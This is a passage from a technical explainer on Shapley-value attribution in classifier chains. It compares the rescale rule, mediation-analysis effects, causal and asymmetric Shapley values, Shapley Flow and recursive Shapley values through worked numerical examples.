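The workshop paper *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) discusses a possible remedy, DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel. This rule separates the inputs that push a unit of a neural network up from those that push it down, calculates Shapley values for the two groups, and then divides each group's credit among its members. On a function of four inputs, a variant of RevealCancel came much closer to exact Shapley values than the rescale rule did.

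The same idea fixes the AND NOT chain. With (0,0) as the baseline, we split the change in ŷ1 into +0.5 from x1 and −0.5 from x2, and treat the two parts as separate players in the last link. Since that link copies its input, they get +0.5 and −0.5, which are the correct attributions. However, this requires running the last link with ŷ1 at 0.5 and −0.5, values that a yes-or-no output never takes. A trained classifier might not handle these values properly, although a link that copies its input does.

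### Credit for a feature that has no effect

Now let ŷ1 be x1 OR x2, and let ŷ2 be x1 AND ŷ1. If x1 is 1, then ŷ1 is 1 and so is ŷ2. If x1 is 0, ŷ2 is 0. ŷ2 always equals x1, so x2 never affects it.

For the example (1,1), the whole-chain credits are therefore 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The rule gives 0.4375 and 0.0625:

| Baseline | Credit of x1 in last link | Credit of ŷ1 in last link | Whole-chain credits (x1, x2) | Credits from the rule (x1, x2) |
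|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0 | 0.4375, 0.0625 |

With (0,0) as the baseline, both x1 and ŷ1 change from 0 to 1. The AND outputs 1 only when both are 1, so the last link splits the credit equally between them. The rule then gives x2 half of ŷ1's share, because x1 and x2 contributed equally to the OR. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Shapley Chains gives the same two totals because all the credits here are positive.

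The last link's Shapley values split the credit by averaging over the two orders in which its inputs can change. In one order, x1 changes to 1 while ŷ1 stays at 0. The chain can never produce this input, because x1 = 1 makes the OR true. The last link outputs 0 for this input, so ŷ1 appears necessary, and x2 gets credit for helping to produce ŷ1.

If we change only the last link's output for this impossible input, from 0 to c, all of the chain's predictions and the whole-chain credits stay the same. But the credit of ŷ1 relative to (0,0) becomes ½(1 − c). Half of that goes to x2, and (0,0) is one of four baselines, so x2 receives (1 − c)/16. This is 0.0625 when c is 0 and 0 when c is 1.

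If we train the last link on correct OR labels, the training data never contains x1 = 1 with an OR of 0, so c depends on the type of classifier, not on the data. A decision tree would probably split on x1 alone, which makes c equal to 1. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would also put some weight on the OR, because it is correlated with x1, and this would lower c. The two chains could make the same yes-or-no predictions on every possible input and still give x2 different credits.

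This is worse than the unrealistic inputs that critics of marginal Shapley values object to. The software would still process a patient whose weight and body mass index don't match, but no patient, however unrealistic, could make this chain send x1 = 1 and ŷ1 = 0 to its last link. Whole-chain attribution can also create unrealistic patients, but it recomputes ŷ1 for each of them, so the last link only receives inputs that the chain can produce.

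RevealCancel does not help here, because x1 and x2 both push the OR in the same direction. The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs. If we use it in both classifiers and pass credit back with signed weights, (1,1) happens to get the correct credits of 0.5 and 0. But (1,0) gets 37/72 and −1/72, so x2 still receives a small credit when it should receive none. Conditional credits are also much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues chose the marginal form partly for that reason, and partly because their rule depends on splitting the value function into an average over single baselines, which the marginal form allows.

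### Labels or probabilities?

A chain can pass on either labels or probabilities. This choice often changes the final predictions, and then the credits should change too. But with the rescale rule, the credits can change even if every final prediction stays the same.

Suppose the first classifier gives the probability

p = 0.495 + 0.2x1 − 0.19x2

and the chain finally predicts 1 if p is above 0.5. This happens exactly when x1 = 1, so for the example (1,1) the whole-chain credits are again 0.5 and 0.

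Either classifier could do the rounding. If the first one rounds p and passes on a label, the label equals x1, and the rule gives the correct credits. If the first one passes on p and the second rounds it, the rule gives badly wrong credits. Between the baseline (0,0) and the input, p rises from 0.495 to 0.505. This change of 0.01 flips the final prediction, so p gets a credit of 1, or 100 per unit of change. The features' credits for p are +0.2 and −0.19, and multiplying them by 100 gives +20 and −19.

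The average credit over the four baselines is 5.25 for x1 and −4.75 for x2. These still sum to 0.5, as they must, but they make no sense as credits because no input can change a yes-or-no prediction by more than 1. Splitting the change in p into its positive and negative parts, as RevealCancel does, gives the correct answer here too.

The danger is greatest when a finely graded score goes into a later model whose output jumps at a threshold, as in tree-based models. This was the setup in the loan experiment, where the neural network's credit score went into a tree-based bank model. Averaging over 100 baselines reduces the effect of an extreme value but doesn't remove it.

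Passing labels instead of probabilities makes exact cancellation more common. In a softer version of the AND NOT chain, the first classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for (1,0), 0.2 for (1,1) and 0.1 for the other two inputs, and the second copies whatever it receives. If it receives the probability, the rule gives the exact whole-chain credits for (1,1), +0.1375 and −0.2625, because no baseline other than (1,1) itself has the same probability. If it receives a label rounded at 0.5, the chain becomes the original one, and the rule gives 0 and −0.25.

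Neither labels nor probabilities are safer in general. Probabilities suit a smooth last link, such as a logistic regression, because small changes in its input cause small changes in its output. With a tree-based last link, labels may be the better choice. Most people will choose between the two for accuracy, though, and the choice will also affect the explanation.

Each classifier's explanation has to use the same form of output that the chain passes on. Explanation software for a logistic regression or a tree-based classifier often works in log-odds, while the chain passes on a probability. The rule can still be applied if we treat the conversion as an extra model with one input. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues converted TreeSHAP credits from log-odds to probabilities in this way, and the order of the most important features changed.

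### When is the approximation worth using?

Chen and colleagues call the rule a biased approximation and say that it may violate axioms that exact methods satisfy. Their example is implementation invariance, which requires two models with the same output for every input to get the same credits. The chain that always outputs x1 violates this axiom, since its credits depend on how the last link treats an input that never occurs.

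They recommend the rule for debugging models and for finding patterns that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model simple enough to interpret directly, but they point out that neither is feasible if several companies own the models. This is a problem for their main application, loan decisions, which are high-stakes. An approximate explanation may still be better than telling applicants only that their credit score was too low, provided that nobody presents it as exact.

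The rule is easiest to justify when direct calculation over the whole chain is too slow. With 22 features and 100 baselines, direct calculation takes about 420 million runs of the chain for each applicant. Sampling needs far fewer runs, but its results vary each time it is repeated.

That variation can matter more than the rule's bias. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues simulated data with 60 features in closely correlated groups, and fed a neural network's output into a tree-based model. They hid all the features, then revealed them in order of importance to see how quickly the model recovered its accuracy. The rescale rule did slightly better than IME with 4,000 samples and KernelSHAP with 2,000. Chen and colleagues suspect this was partly due to noise in the sampled estimates.

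Many classifier chains are small enough to avoid the problem. A chain with ten features has only 1,024 sets of known features, so 100 baselines require about 100,000 runs per example, which a computer can often complete in seconds. For larger chains, an analyst could use the rule for most examples and run a long sampling calculation on a few dozen of them to see how much the two sets of credits differ.

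## What counts as a direct effect, and what as an indirect one?

Shapley Chains and the generalised rescale rule pass credit back through earlier outputs, but neither has an independent definition of direct or indirect effects. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how causes act through intermediate variables, provides one. Researchers normally apply it to treatments and patients, but it is easier to apply to a classifier chain.

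### Four effects in a two-output chain

The standard definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001. Take an example x and a baseline b that differ only in the features whose effect we want to know. In a chain with ŷ1 = h1(x) and ŷ2 = h2(x, ŷ1), changing b to x has these effects on ŷ2:

| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | h2(x, h1(x)) − h2(b, h1(b)) |
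| Controlled direct, with ŷ1 held at m | h2(x, m) − h2(b, m) |
| Natural direct | h2(x, h1(b)) − h2(b, h1(b)) |
| Natural indirect | h2(b, h1(x)) − h2(b, h1(b)) |

The natural direct effect is the change in the last link's output when the features move from baseline to x but ŷ1 stays at its baseline value. The natural indirect effect is the change in that output when the features stay at baseline but ŷ1 takes the value that x would have produced. In a longer chain, ŷ1 stands for all the earlier outputs together.

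For example, if the last link computes XOR as 2·OR − x1 − x2, changing x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 0 has a total effect of 1. With OR held at 0, the change in x1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the natural direct effect is −1. With x1 held at 0, switching OR to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2, so the natural indirect effect is +2, and the two effects add up to the total.

Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is held at a normal dose. A controlled indirect effect cannot be defined, because holding a variable constant can block the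 path through aspirin but not the drug's direct path.

Natural effects suit questions about why something happened. In Pearl's hiring example, the natural direct effect of sex is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as if they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men instead had the qualifications they would have had as women.

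### Why a chain needs no causal assumptions

Natural effects are hard to measure in real patients. To find the drug's natural direct effect, a researcher must give patients the drug while keeping their aspirin at the level they would have chosen without the drug. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. Researchers therefore rely on assumptions, for instance that no unmeasured factor influences both aspirin use and recovery.

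A classifier chain is a program, so an analyst can run it repeatedly on the same example. Two runs of h1 give ŷ1 for b and x, and four runs of h2 give its output for every combination of old and new features with old and new ŷ1. Subtracting these outputs gives all four effects. A controlled effect at any other value of ŷ1 takes two more runs. None of these calculations requires assumptions about how obesity causes psoriasis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines counterfactual outputs inside trained models in the same way, by replacing one value and holding all other external factors fixed.

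Two of the four runs mix features from one input with a ŷ1 from the other. Natural effects can therefore depend on combinations that the chain never produces, as last-link Shapley values can.

### When the output needs both routes

Consider again the chain that computes ŷ1 = x1 OR x2 and then ŷ2 = x1 AND ŷ1. Keep x2 at 0 and change x1 from 0 to 1, which also changes ŷ1 from 0 to 1. The last link gives these outputs:

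| x1 in the last link | ŷ1 in the last link | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 1, but the natural direct and natural indirect effects are both 0, because the direct and indirect changes must occur together to affect the outcome. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, use an equivalent example and object that this decomposition explains none of the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical version from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two must then act together against the disease.

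The gap between the total effect and the sum of the natural effects is

h2(x, h1(x)) − h2(x, h1(b)) − h2(b, h1(x)) + h2(b, h1(b))

This quantity, which mediation researchers call the mediated interaction, is zero whenever the last link is a function of the features plus a function of ŷ1, as every linear link is. In the AND chain it is 1. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which reports the mediated interaction separately instead of assigning it to either route.

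The direction of the change matters too. If x1 goes from 1 back to 0, the natural direct, natural indirect and total effects are all −1, because either change alone is enough to turn the output off, while turning it on requires both. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. For the change from 0 to 1, this gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

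One way to make the parts add up is to change one route first, then measure the other route's effect from there. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes "pure" effects, measured with the other route still at baseline, from "total" effects, measured after the other route has changed. Adding the pure direct effect to the total indirect effect gives 0 + 1, so all the credit is indirect, while adding the total direct effect to the pure indirect effect gives 1 + 0, so all of it is direct. Singal and Michailidis call this kind of fix ad hoc because the answer depends on which route comes first.

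They recommend averaging over the possible orders, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. Last-link Shapley values, and therefore the generalised rescale rule, divide the 1 in the same way. Averaging is a reasonable convention because it treats the two routes alike. However, the four outputs in the table establish only that the output needs both changes, so they do not favour this division over the other two.

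Interaction can also make the parts add up to more than the total. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected, and the reason could have been her gender or her credit.

We can write the bank's policy as a chain in which ŷ1 is "failed a credit check" and ŷ2 is "male AND NOT ŷ1". Changing Alice's gender has a total effect of 0, because a man with bad credit would fail the check. Its natural direct effect is 1, because a man who had not failed a check would get the loan, and its natural indirect effect is 0. Changing her credit has no effect of any kind while she remains a woman. So the natural direct effect attributes the decision to gender alone, and Urbaniak and colleagues defend the same attribution.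 They note that SHAP tends to divide responsibility roughly equally between gender and credit.

### Causal Shapley values

Mediation analysis compares an example with one baseline and changes a chosen feature. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, bring the same distinction into Shapley values, where many features share the credit. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

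The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the features in S to their values. Unknown features that depend causally on S then change, but the causes of S do not. Under the marginal rule, no unknown features change, while under the conditional rule, all those correlated with S change.

When feature i joins a set of known features S, its marginal contribution has two parts:

- The direct part is the change in the average prediction when the model receives the actual value of feature i, with the other unknown features still distributed as before.
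- The indirect part is the further change when those other features adjust to the intervention on feature i.

For each ordering of the features, Heskes and colleagues split feature i's contribution into a direct part, measured before the other features adjust, and an indirect part, measured afterwards. Averaging each part over all orderings gives a direct and an indirect Shapley value, which sum to the feature's causal Shapley value. In mediation analysis, the two parts correspond to a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect, so any interaction between feature i and the features it influences counts as indirect.

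Their main illustration is a linear model that ignores its first feature, f(x1, x2) = βx2. Both features have mean 0, and the average of x2 given x1 is αx1. Think of x1 as the season, x2 as the temperature and the output as predicted bicycle rentals. Every method they compare then gives one of three patterns of credit. The last column uses invented values for a mild winter day, with α = 0.8, β = 1, x1 = −1 and x2 = 0:

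| Pattern | Credit of x1 (all indirect) | Credit of x2 (all direct) | Mild winter day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx2 | 0, 0 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx1 | βx2 − ½αβx1 | −0.4, +0.4 |
| Root cause | αβx1 | βx2 − αβx1 | −0.8, +0.8 |

If we set the season first, the expected temperature drops to −0.8, and then setting the temperature to its actual value brings the prediction back up to 0, which gives the root-cause pattern. If we set the temperature first, setting the season afterwards makes no difference, which gives the direct-only pattern. The evenly split pattern is the average of the two.

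Which pattern a method produces depends on how the features are related in the world:

| Relation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 affects x2 | direct only | evenly split | evenly split |
| x2 affects x1 | direct only | evenly split | direct only |
| A common cause affects both | direct only | evenly split | direct only |
| Each affects the other | direct only | evenly split | evenly split |

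Only the causal column varies. The marginal and conditional rules use the same data distribution in all four cases and can't tell them apart.

Heskes and colleagues also trained a tree-based model on real rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted about 6,100 to 6,200 rentals for each. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also reflected the season, so they differed between the two days, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The researchers argue that this matches how people explain events, which is by comparing them with what is normal, but they leave it to future user studies to confirm that people find these explanations more useful.

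### What happens if one imposes an order

Root-cause credit comes from an earlier paper, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which keeps the efficiency, additivity and dummy axioms but drops symmetry. It averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, and it uses the conditional value function.

The restriction can change an explanation considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, so placing it first gives it credit for the information it carries about them.

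Heskes and colleagues use XOR to show a drawback of asymmetric Shapley values. If x1 and x2 are independent fair coins and the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of ¼. Suppose an analyst then declares that x1 comes before x2. Learning x1 leaves the expected output at ½, so x1 gets 0. Learning x2 then raises it to 1, so x2 gets ½. The credits change even if the causal link from x1 to x2 has zero strength, in which case the data and the model are the same as before. With symmetric causal Shapley values, each feature still gets ¼.

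Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks trained on samples from this problem. As they reduced the dependence between the coins to zero, the symmetric causal values approached the marginal ones, while the asymmetric values stayed far apart. They still see a use for asymmetric values when the features have a clear order in time.

### Effects in the world and effects in the model

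It is easy to confuse how the features affect each other in the world, as when winter lowers the temperature, with how the inputs affect an output inside the model, as when predicted obesity raises predicted psoriasis.

Janzing and colleagues separate direct from indirect effects by distinguishing a feature of the real object from the number fed into the algorithm. Changing the number for "season" does not change the number for "temperature", even though the real season affects the real temperature. The do-formula then reduces to the marginal rule and requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause the output. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop the distinction, because otherwise a root cause such as a genetic marker could get no credit for acting through other features.

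"Direct" can coherently mean two different things here. Heskes and colleagues call an effect direct if it does not pass through another feature, whereas in a classifier chain a contribution is direct if it does not pass through an earlier output. Heskes and colleagues write that marginal Shapley values "can only represent direct effects", which is true in their sense. But marginal values for the whole-chain function include influence through earlier outputs, which is indirect in the chain sense.

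The invented psoriasis chain can show both meanings at once. Its whole-chain function is 0.4g + 0.3a + 0.3d, where activity and diet act only through predicted obesity. Suppose that, in the world, genetic risk makes inactivity more likely: 75% of people with the risk are inactive, and 25% of people without it. For an inactive patient with a poor diet and no genetic risk, the credits are:

| Feature | In the model: direct | In the model: through predicted obesity | Causal Shapley: direct | Causal Shapley: through other features |
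|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.0375 |
| Activity | 0 | +0.15 | +0.1875 | 0 |
| Diet | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

Both pairs of columns add up to 0.1. Activity's credit is entirely indirect in the model and entirely direct in the causal Shapley values. It is also larger in the causal Shapley values, because inactivity is more surprising in someone without the genetic risk.

Influence within a model sometimes runs in the opposite direction from influence in society. In the Adult Income chain, working hours affected predicted occupation through predicted sex, whereas Frye and colleagues treated sex as a cause of working hours in society.

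Answering the question about the world also requires knowledge that the chain can't provide. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal values, the user must also specify which groups of features have an unmeasured common cause. If any of this information is wrong, the credits will be wrong too.

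Neither approach explains what would happen to the patient's skin. If a model relies on a symptom of psoriasis, treating that symptom could lower the prediction without changing the disease. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a related method, do-Shapley values, replaces the prediction f(X) in the value function with the real outcome Y.

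### Should an earlier output keep some credit?

The do-formula can also describe the chain itself, with the program as the causal structure. The features and ŷ1 are then all players in the last link. Setting a feature updates ŷ1 through h1, and setting ŷ1 overrides h1 without changing the features. To keep the calculation simple, let the three psoriasis features be independent again. For the same patient, three rules divide the credit as follows:

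| Rule | Genetics | Activity | Diet | Predicted obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule in the last link | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Do-formula, all orders | −0.2 | +0.075 | +0.075 | +0.15 |
| Do-formula, features before predicted obesity | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

The three patterns from the bicycle example apply here too. Under the marginal rule, predicted obesity keeps all of its credit. If we average over all orders, it keeps half and the features that produced it share the rest. If the features always come first, it passes all of its credit to them, and they get their whole-chain Shapley values.

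That last result holds for any chain whose earlier outputs are fixed functions of the features. While some features are unknown, the do-formula draws them from the background and recomputes ŷ1, exactly as whole-chain attribution does. Once all the features are known, ŷ1 is also known and provides no further information.

Any credit assigned to ŷ1 is therefore subtracted from the features' credit. An analyst may want this, for example to tell a loan applicant how much their credit score mattered. But the two attributions must be kept separate, because adding the +0.3 for predicted obesity to the features' whole-chain credits would count the same influence twice and give a total of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

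In practice, an intermediate variable usually passes on the effects of earlier variables and also adds variation of its own. A person's weight, for example, depends on diet and activity but also on many factors that no dataset records. Sun and colleagues criticise methods that let only the first variables in a causal graph make a contribution of their own. In their example, X2 is the sum of X1 and an independent term, X1 and that term are both uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of X1 and X2. They explain the output at X1 = 1 and X2 = 2.

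Symmetric causal Shapley values average over both orders, which gives X1 a credit of ¾ and X2 a credit of 1¼. Sun and colleagues consider this misleading, because X2 gets credit for what came from X1. Their own method credits individual connections between variables and gives 1½ to X1 and ½ to X2.

The objection to inherited credit is fair, but the numbers come partly from an inconsistent baseline. The calculation starts from an output of 0, which requires X2's own part to be 0, but it uses that part's average of ½ once X1 is set. If X2's own part stayed at 0 until X2 was set, X1 and X2 would get 1 each when X1 comes first. That seems right, since X1 adds 1 to the final value of 2 and X2's own part adds the other 1.

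An ordinary classifier chain has no such independent part, because h1 always returns the same ŷ1 for the same features, but a chain that draws ŷ1 at random from a predicted probability does. Suppose a patient is inactive but eats well, so the psoriasis chain gives a 0.5 probability of obesity, and the draw is "obese". When the features come first in the ordering, activity gets +0.15 and diet gets −0.15. The draw then raises the psoriasis score by 0.6 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, which can't be attributed to any feature.

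## Can credit be given to routes instead of features?

Passing credit back can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the final output. In the chain where ŷ1 is x1 OR x2 and ŷ2 is x1 AND ŷ1, the final output always equals x1, yet x2 gets some of the credit. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids this error by following each feature's change all the way to the final output before changing the next feature. It credits the routes along which the changes travel.

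### Following a change to the output

Shapley Flow works on a graph in which an arrow, or edge, runs from each variable to everything computed from it. The AND chain has four edges: x1→ŷ1, x2→ŷ1, x1→ŷ2 and ŷ1→ŷ2. They form three routes to ŷ2, one directly from x1, one from x1 through ŷ1, and one from x2 through ŷ1.

The calculation for one baseline goes as follows:

1. Set every feature to its baseline value and compute all the outputs.
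2. Change one feature to its value in the explained example.
3. Send the new value along one of the feature's edges, and recompute the output at the other end. If that is an earlier output, send its new value along its own edges in the same way, until the change reaches the final output.
4. Credit any change in the final output to the route just followed.
5. Follow the feature's remaining edges, then move on to the next feature.

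Shapley Flow sends new values through the graph by depth-first search. Until a new value travels along an edge, the classifier at the other end keeps using the old one. The result depends on the order of the features and of each variable's edges, so the method averages over all possible orders. An edge's credit is the sum of the credits of all the routes that use it.

The AND chain has four orders, because either feature can go first and x1 can use either of its edges first. With (0,0) as the baseline and (1,1) as the explained example, ŷ2 rises from 0 to 1, and the credits are:

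| Order | x1 directly | x1 through ŷ1 | x2 through ŷ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 directly, x1 through ŷ1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 through ŷ1, x1 directly, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1 directly, x1 through ŷ1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1 through ŷ1, x1 directly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first order, the last link receives x1 = 1 while ŷ1 is still 0, so the AND stays at 0. The change in x1 then turns ŷ1 on, which turns ŷ2 on, so the route through ŷ1 gets the credit. In the other three orders, ŷ1 is already 1 when the last link receives x1 = 1.

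For the same baseline, passing credit back gives 0.5 to x1 directly, 0.25 to x1 through ŷ1, and 0.25 to x2. Shapley Flow gives x2 no credit because changing it never affects the output. When x2 changes, either x1 has already set ŷ1 to 1, or x1 is still 0 and the AND is false.

The same reasoning applies to any chain. Once Shapley Flow has finished updating a feature, every classifier has up-to-date inputs, and the final output is what the whole chain would predict for that mixture of old and new features. The credits for each feature's routes therefore add up to its whole-chain Shapley value. Averaged over all four baselines, the AND chain's credits are 0.4375, 0.0625 and 0, which gives x1 the correct total of 0.5.

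This also prevents the cancellation that affected the generalised rescale rule. For the move from (0,0) to (1,1) in the AND NOT chain, the rule gives both features 0, while Shapley Flow gives x1 +0.5 and x2 −0.5. These separate credits are visible only on the routes, because the edge ŷ1→ŷ2 carries both and they sum to 0.

### How the split between routes works

With two outputs, we can write the calculation as a formula. Let S be the features that already have their new values, and let S+i be the same set with feature i added. Write h2(S, T) for the last link's output when it receives new values for the features in S, along with the ŷ1 that the first classifier gives when the features in T have their new values. When feature i joins S, its direct credit is

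½ [h2(S+i, S) − h2(S, S)] + ½ [h2(S+i, S+i) − h2(S, S+i)]

The first bracket is the direct effect of feature i before ŷ1 changes, and the second is its direct effect afterwards. The feature's total contribution is h2(S+i, S+i) − h2(S, S), and the part that isn't direct is indirect. Averaging over S with the usual Shapley weights gives the final credits.

For x1 in the AND chain, the direct credit is 0.5 if x2 hasn't changed yet and 1 if it has. The average is 0.75, as before.

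The formula still uses impossible inputs. In the first of the four orders, the last link receives x1 = 1 with ŷ1 = 0. If it outputs c instead of 0 for that input, the direct route gets (3 + c)/4 and the route through ŷ1 gets (1 − c)/4. x2 gets 0 whatever c is, unlike under the rescale rule.

Some dependence on c is reasonable. If the last link is a decision tree that uses only x1, then c is 1 and the direct route gets all the credit, which correctly describes the tree. But as with the rescale rule, the training data may not determine c. Shapley Flow makes the feature totals reliable, but its division of credit among routes still describes only one particular last link.

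### Boundary consistency

Wang and colleagues derive their method from an axiom they call boundary consistency. A boundary divides the graph into inputs and a "model" to be explained. In the AND chain, if we treat only the last classifier as the model, the edges x1→ŷ2 and ŷ1→ŷ2 cross the boundary. If we treat both classifiers as the model, x1→ŷ2, x1→ŷ1 and x2→ŷ1 cross it. The direct edge x1→ŷ2 crosses both boundaries, so the axiom requires it to get the same credit in both cases.

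Ordinary Shapley values fail this requirement if we treat the crossing edges as players:

| Edge | Last link as the model | Both classifiers as the model | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1→ŷ2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| ŷ1→ŷ2 | 1/2 | inside the model | 1/4 |
| x1→ŷ1 | outside the model | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x2→ŷ1 | outside the model | 1/6 | 0 |

The direct edge gets 2/3 when both classifiers are treated as the model, because it completes the AND unless it comes first among the three edges. It gets only 1/2 when just the last link is treated as the model, because there are then two edges and either may come last. The argument for the axiom is that showing more of a model's internal steps shouldn't change the credit of an edge outside them.

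Depth-first search satisfies the axiom because each message has its full effect on the output before another begins. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency together with their versions of efficiency, dummy and linearity. Efficiency requires the credits across each boundary to sum to the change in prediction. Wang and colleagues don't list symmetry separately because giving every permitted order equal weight ensures it.

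The credits can still depend on how we draw the graph. Suppose ŷ1 and ŷ2 both copy a feature x, and ŷ3 is x AND ŷ1 AND ŷ2. When x changes from 0 to 1, the last of its three routes to carry the change gets all the credit, so each route averages 1/3 over all orderings. If we draw ŷ1 and ŷ2 as one node holding both values, there are only two routes, and the direct one gets 1/2. An analyst who wants only a direct and an indirect credit has to decide whether to group the earlier outputs before or after the calculation.

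### Does the method need a known causal graph?

Ayad and colleagues considered Shapley Flow when they developed Shapley Chains. They object that it reduces interactions between features to causality and assumes that an accurate causal graph is available. They also point out that its designers intended it for models with one output.

The objection about the graph is fair for the applications Wang and colleagues had in mind. In one experiment, they predicted survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people in a national nutrition survey. They drew the causal graph from what they describe as their limited understanding, with age, race and sex as root causes. They then trained tree-based models to predict each variable from its causes, and added noise variables for the variation these models couldn't explain. A mistake at any of these steps could change the credits.

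For a classifier chain, the graph is the chain's own computation and the functions at its nodes are the trained classifiers, so neither has to be estimated. Shapley Chains uses the same graph when it passes credit back from ŷ2 to ŷ1 and then to the features. An analyst can handle several outputs by running Shapley Flow once for each, treating that output as the end of the graph.

The objection still applies to questions about the world, which the chain's graph can't answer.

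### The linear test

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, for which the correct direct and indirect effects are easy to calculate. They used the nutrition survey and a synthetic graph with ten nodes and random connections. The table gives the mean absolute error over 1,000 examples:

| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, survey | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
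| Marginal Shapley values | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because linear models have no interactions. A change sent along an edge has the same effect whatever else has changed, so every order gives the same credits and a single order is enough. The credit for a route is the change in the feature multiplied by the coefficients along that route. Natural direct and indirect effects would also be exactly right here. The other methods in the table give each variable only one number, so they could hardly match two different targets.

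Wang and colleagues call this a sanity check. The difficult cases are those like the AND chain, where the output changes only if two routes both change, and there is no agreed correct split of credit to compare with.

In one of their non-linear examples, which compares a 40-year-old in the survey with a 35-year-old, age got a credit of +0.10 from marginal Shapley values, +0.16 from asymmetric ones and −0.26 from conditional ones. The negative credit would suggest that being older protected this person. It arose because the person's magnesium level is typical of someone older than 40, so once that level was known, learning the actual age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow showed age raising the risk, and its extra detail showed that part of this effect went through blood pressure.

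### The recursive Shapley value

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced a similar method, the recursive Shapley value, which Singal and Michailidis extended in 2024 to graphs with random noise. The method treats credit as a flow that starts at the top of the graph. It first divides the total change in the output among the features, using ordinary Shapley values for the whole graph. It then divides each feature's credit among its outgoing edges and continues down the graph until all the credit has reached the output.

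Their introductory example has one feature and three routes:

X2 = 2X1

X3 = 3X1

Y = 5X1 + X2 + X3

When X1 changes from 0 to 1, Y changes from 0 to 10, so X1 gets all 10 units of credit. Of these, 2 flow through X2, 3 through X3, and 5 directly to Y.

To divide a variable's credit among its edges, the method asks how much credit the variable would have received if only some of those edges had carried its change. The others would have kept sending their baseline values. In the AND chain, x1 starts with a credit of 1 and has two outgoing edges:

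- If neither edge carries the change, x1 gets 0.
- If only the direct edge does, the output becomes x1 AND x2, and x1 gets 0.5.
- If only the edge to ŷ1 does, the last link still receives x1 = 0, and x1 gets 0.
- If both do, x1 gets 1.

The Shapley value of the direct edge is ½ · (0.5 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.75, and the edge to ŷ1 gets 0.25. Shapley Flow assigns the same credits. The two methods agree on every chain with two outputs, because only the features in such a chain have more than one outgoing edge.

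They can disagree when an earlier output feeds two later ones. Suppose ŷ1 is the average of x1 and x2, which feed no other output. Let ŷ2 be 1 if ŷ1 is above 0.75, and let ŷ3 be 1 if ŷ2 is 1 and ŷ1 is above 0.25. Changing (x1, x2) from (0,0) to (1,1) changes ŷ3 from 0 to 1, and we want to divide the credit for that change between the edges ŷ1→ŷ3 and ŷ1→ŷ2.

| Method | ŷ1→ŷ3 | ŷ1→ŷ2 |
|---|---|---|
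| Shapley Flow | 0 | 1 |
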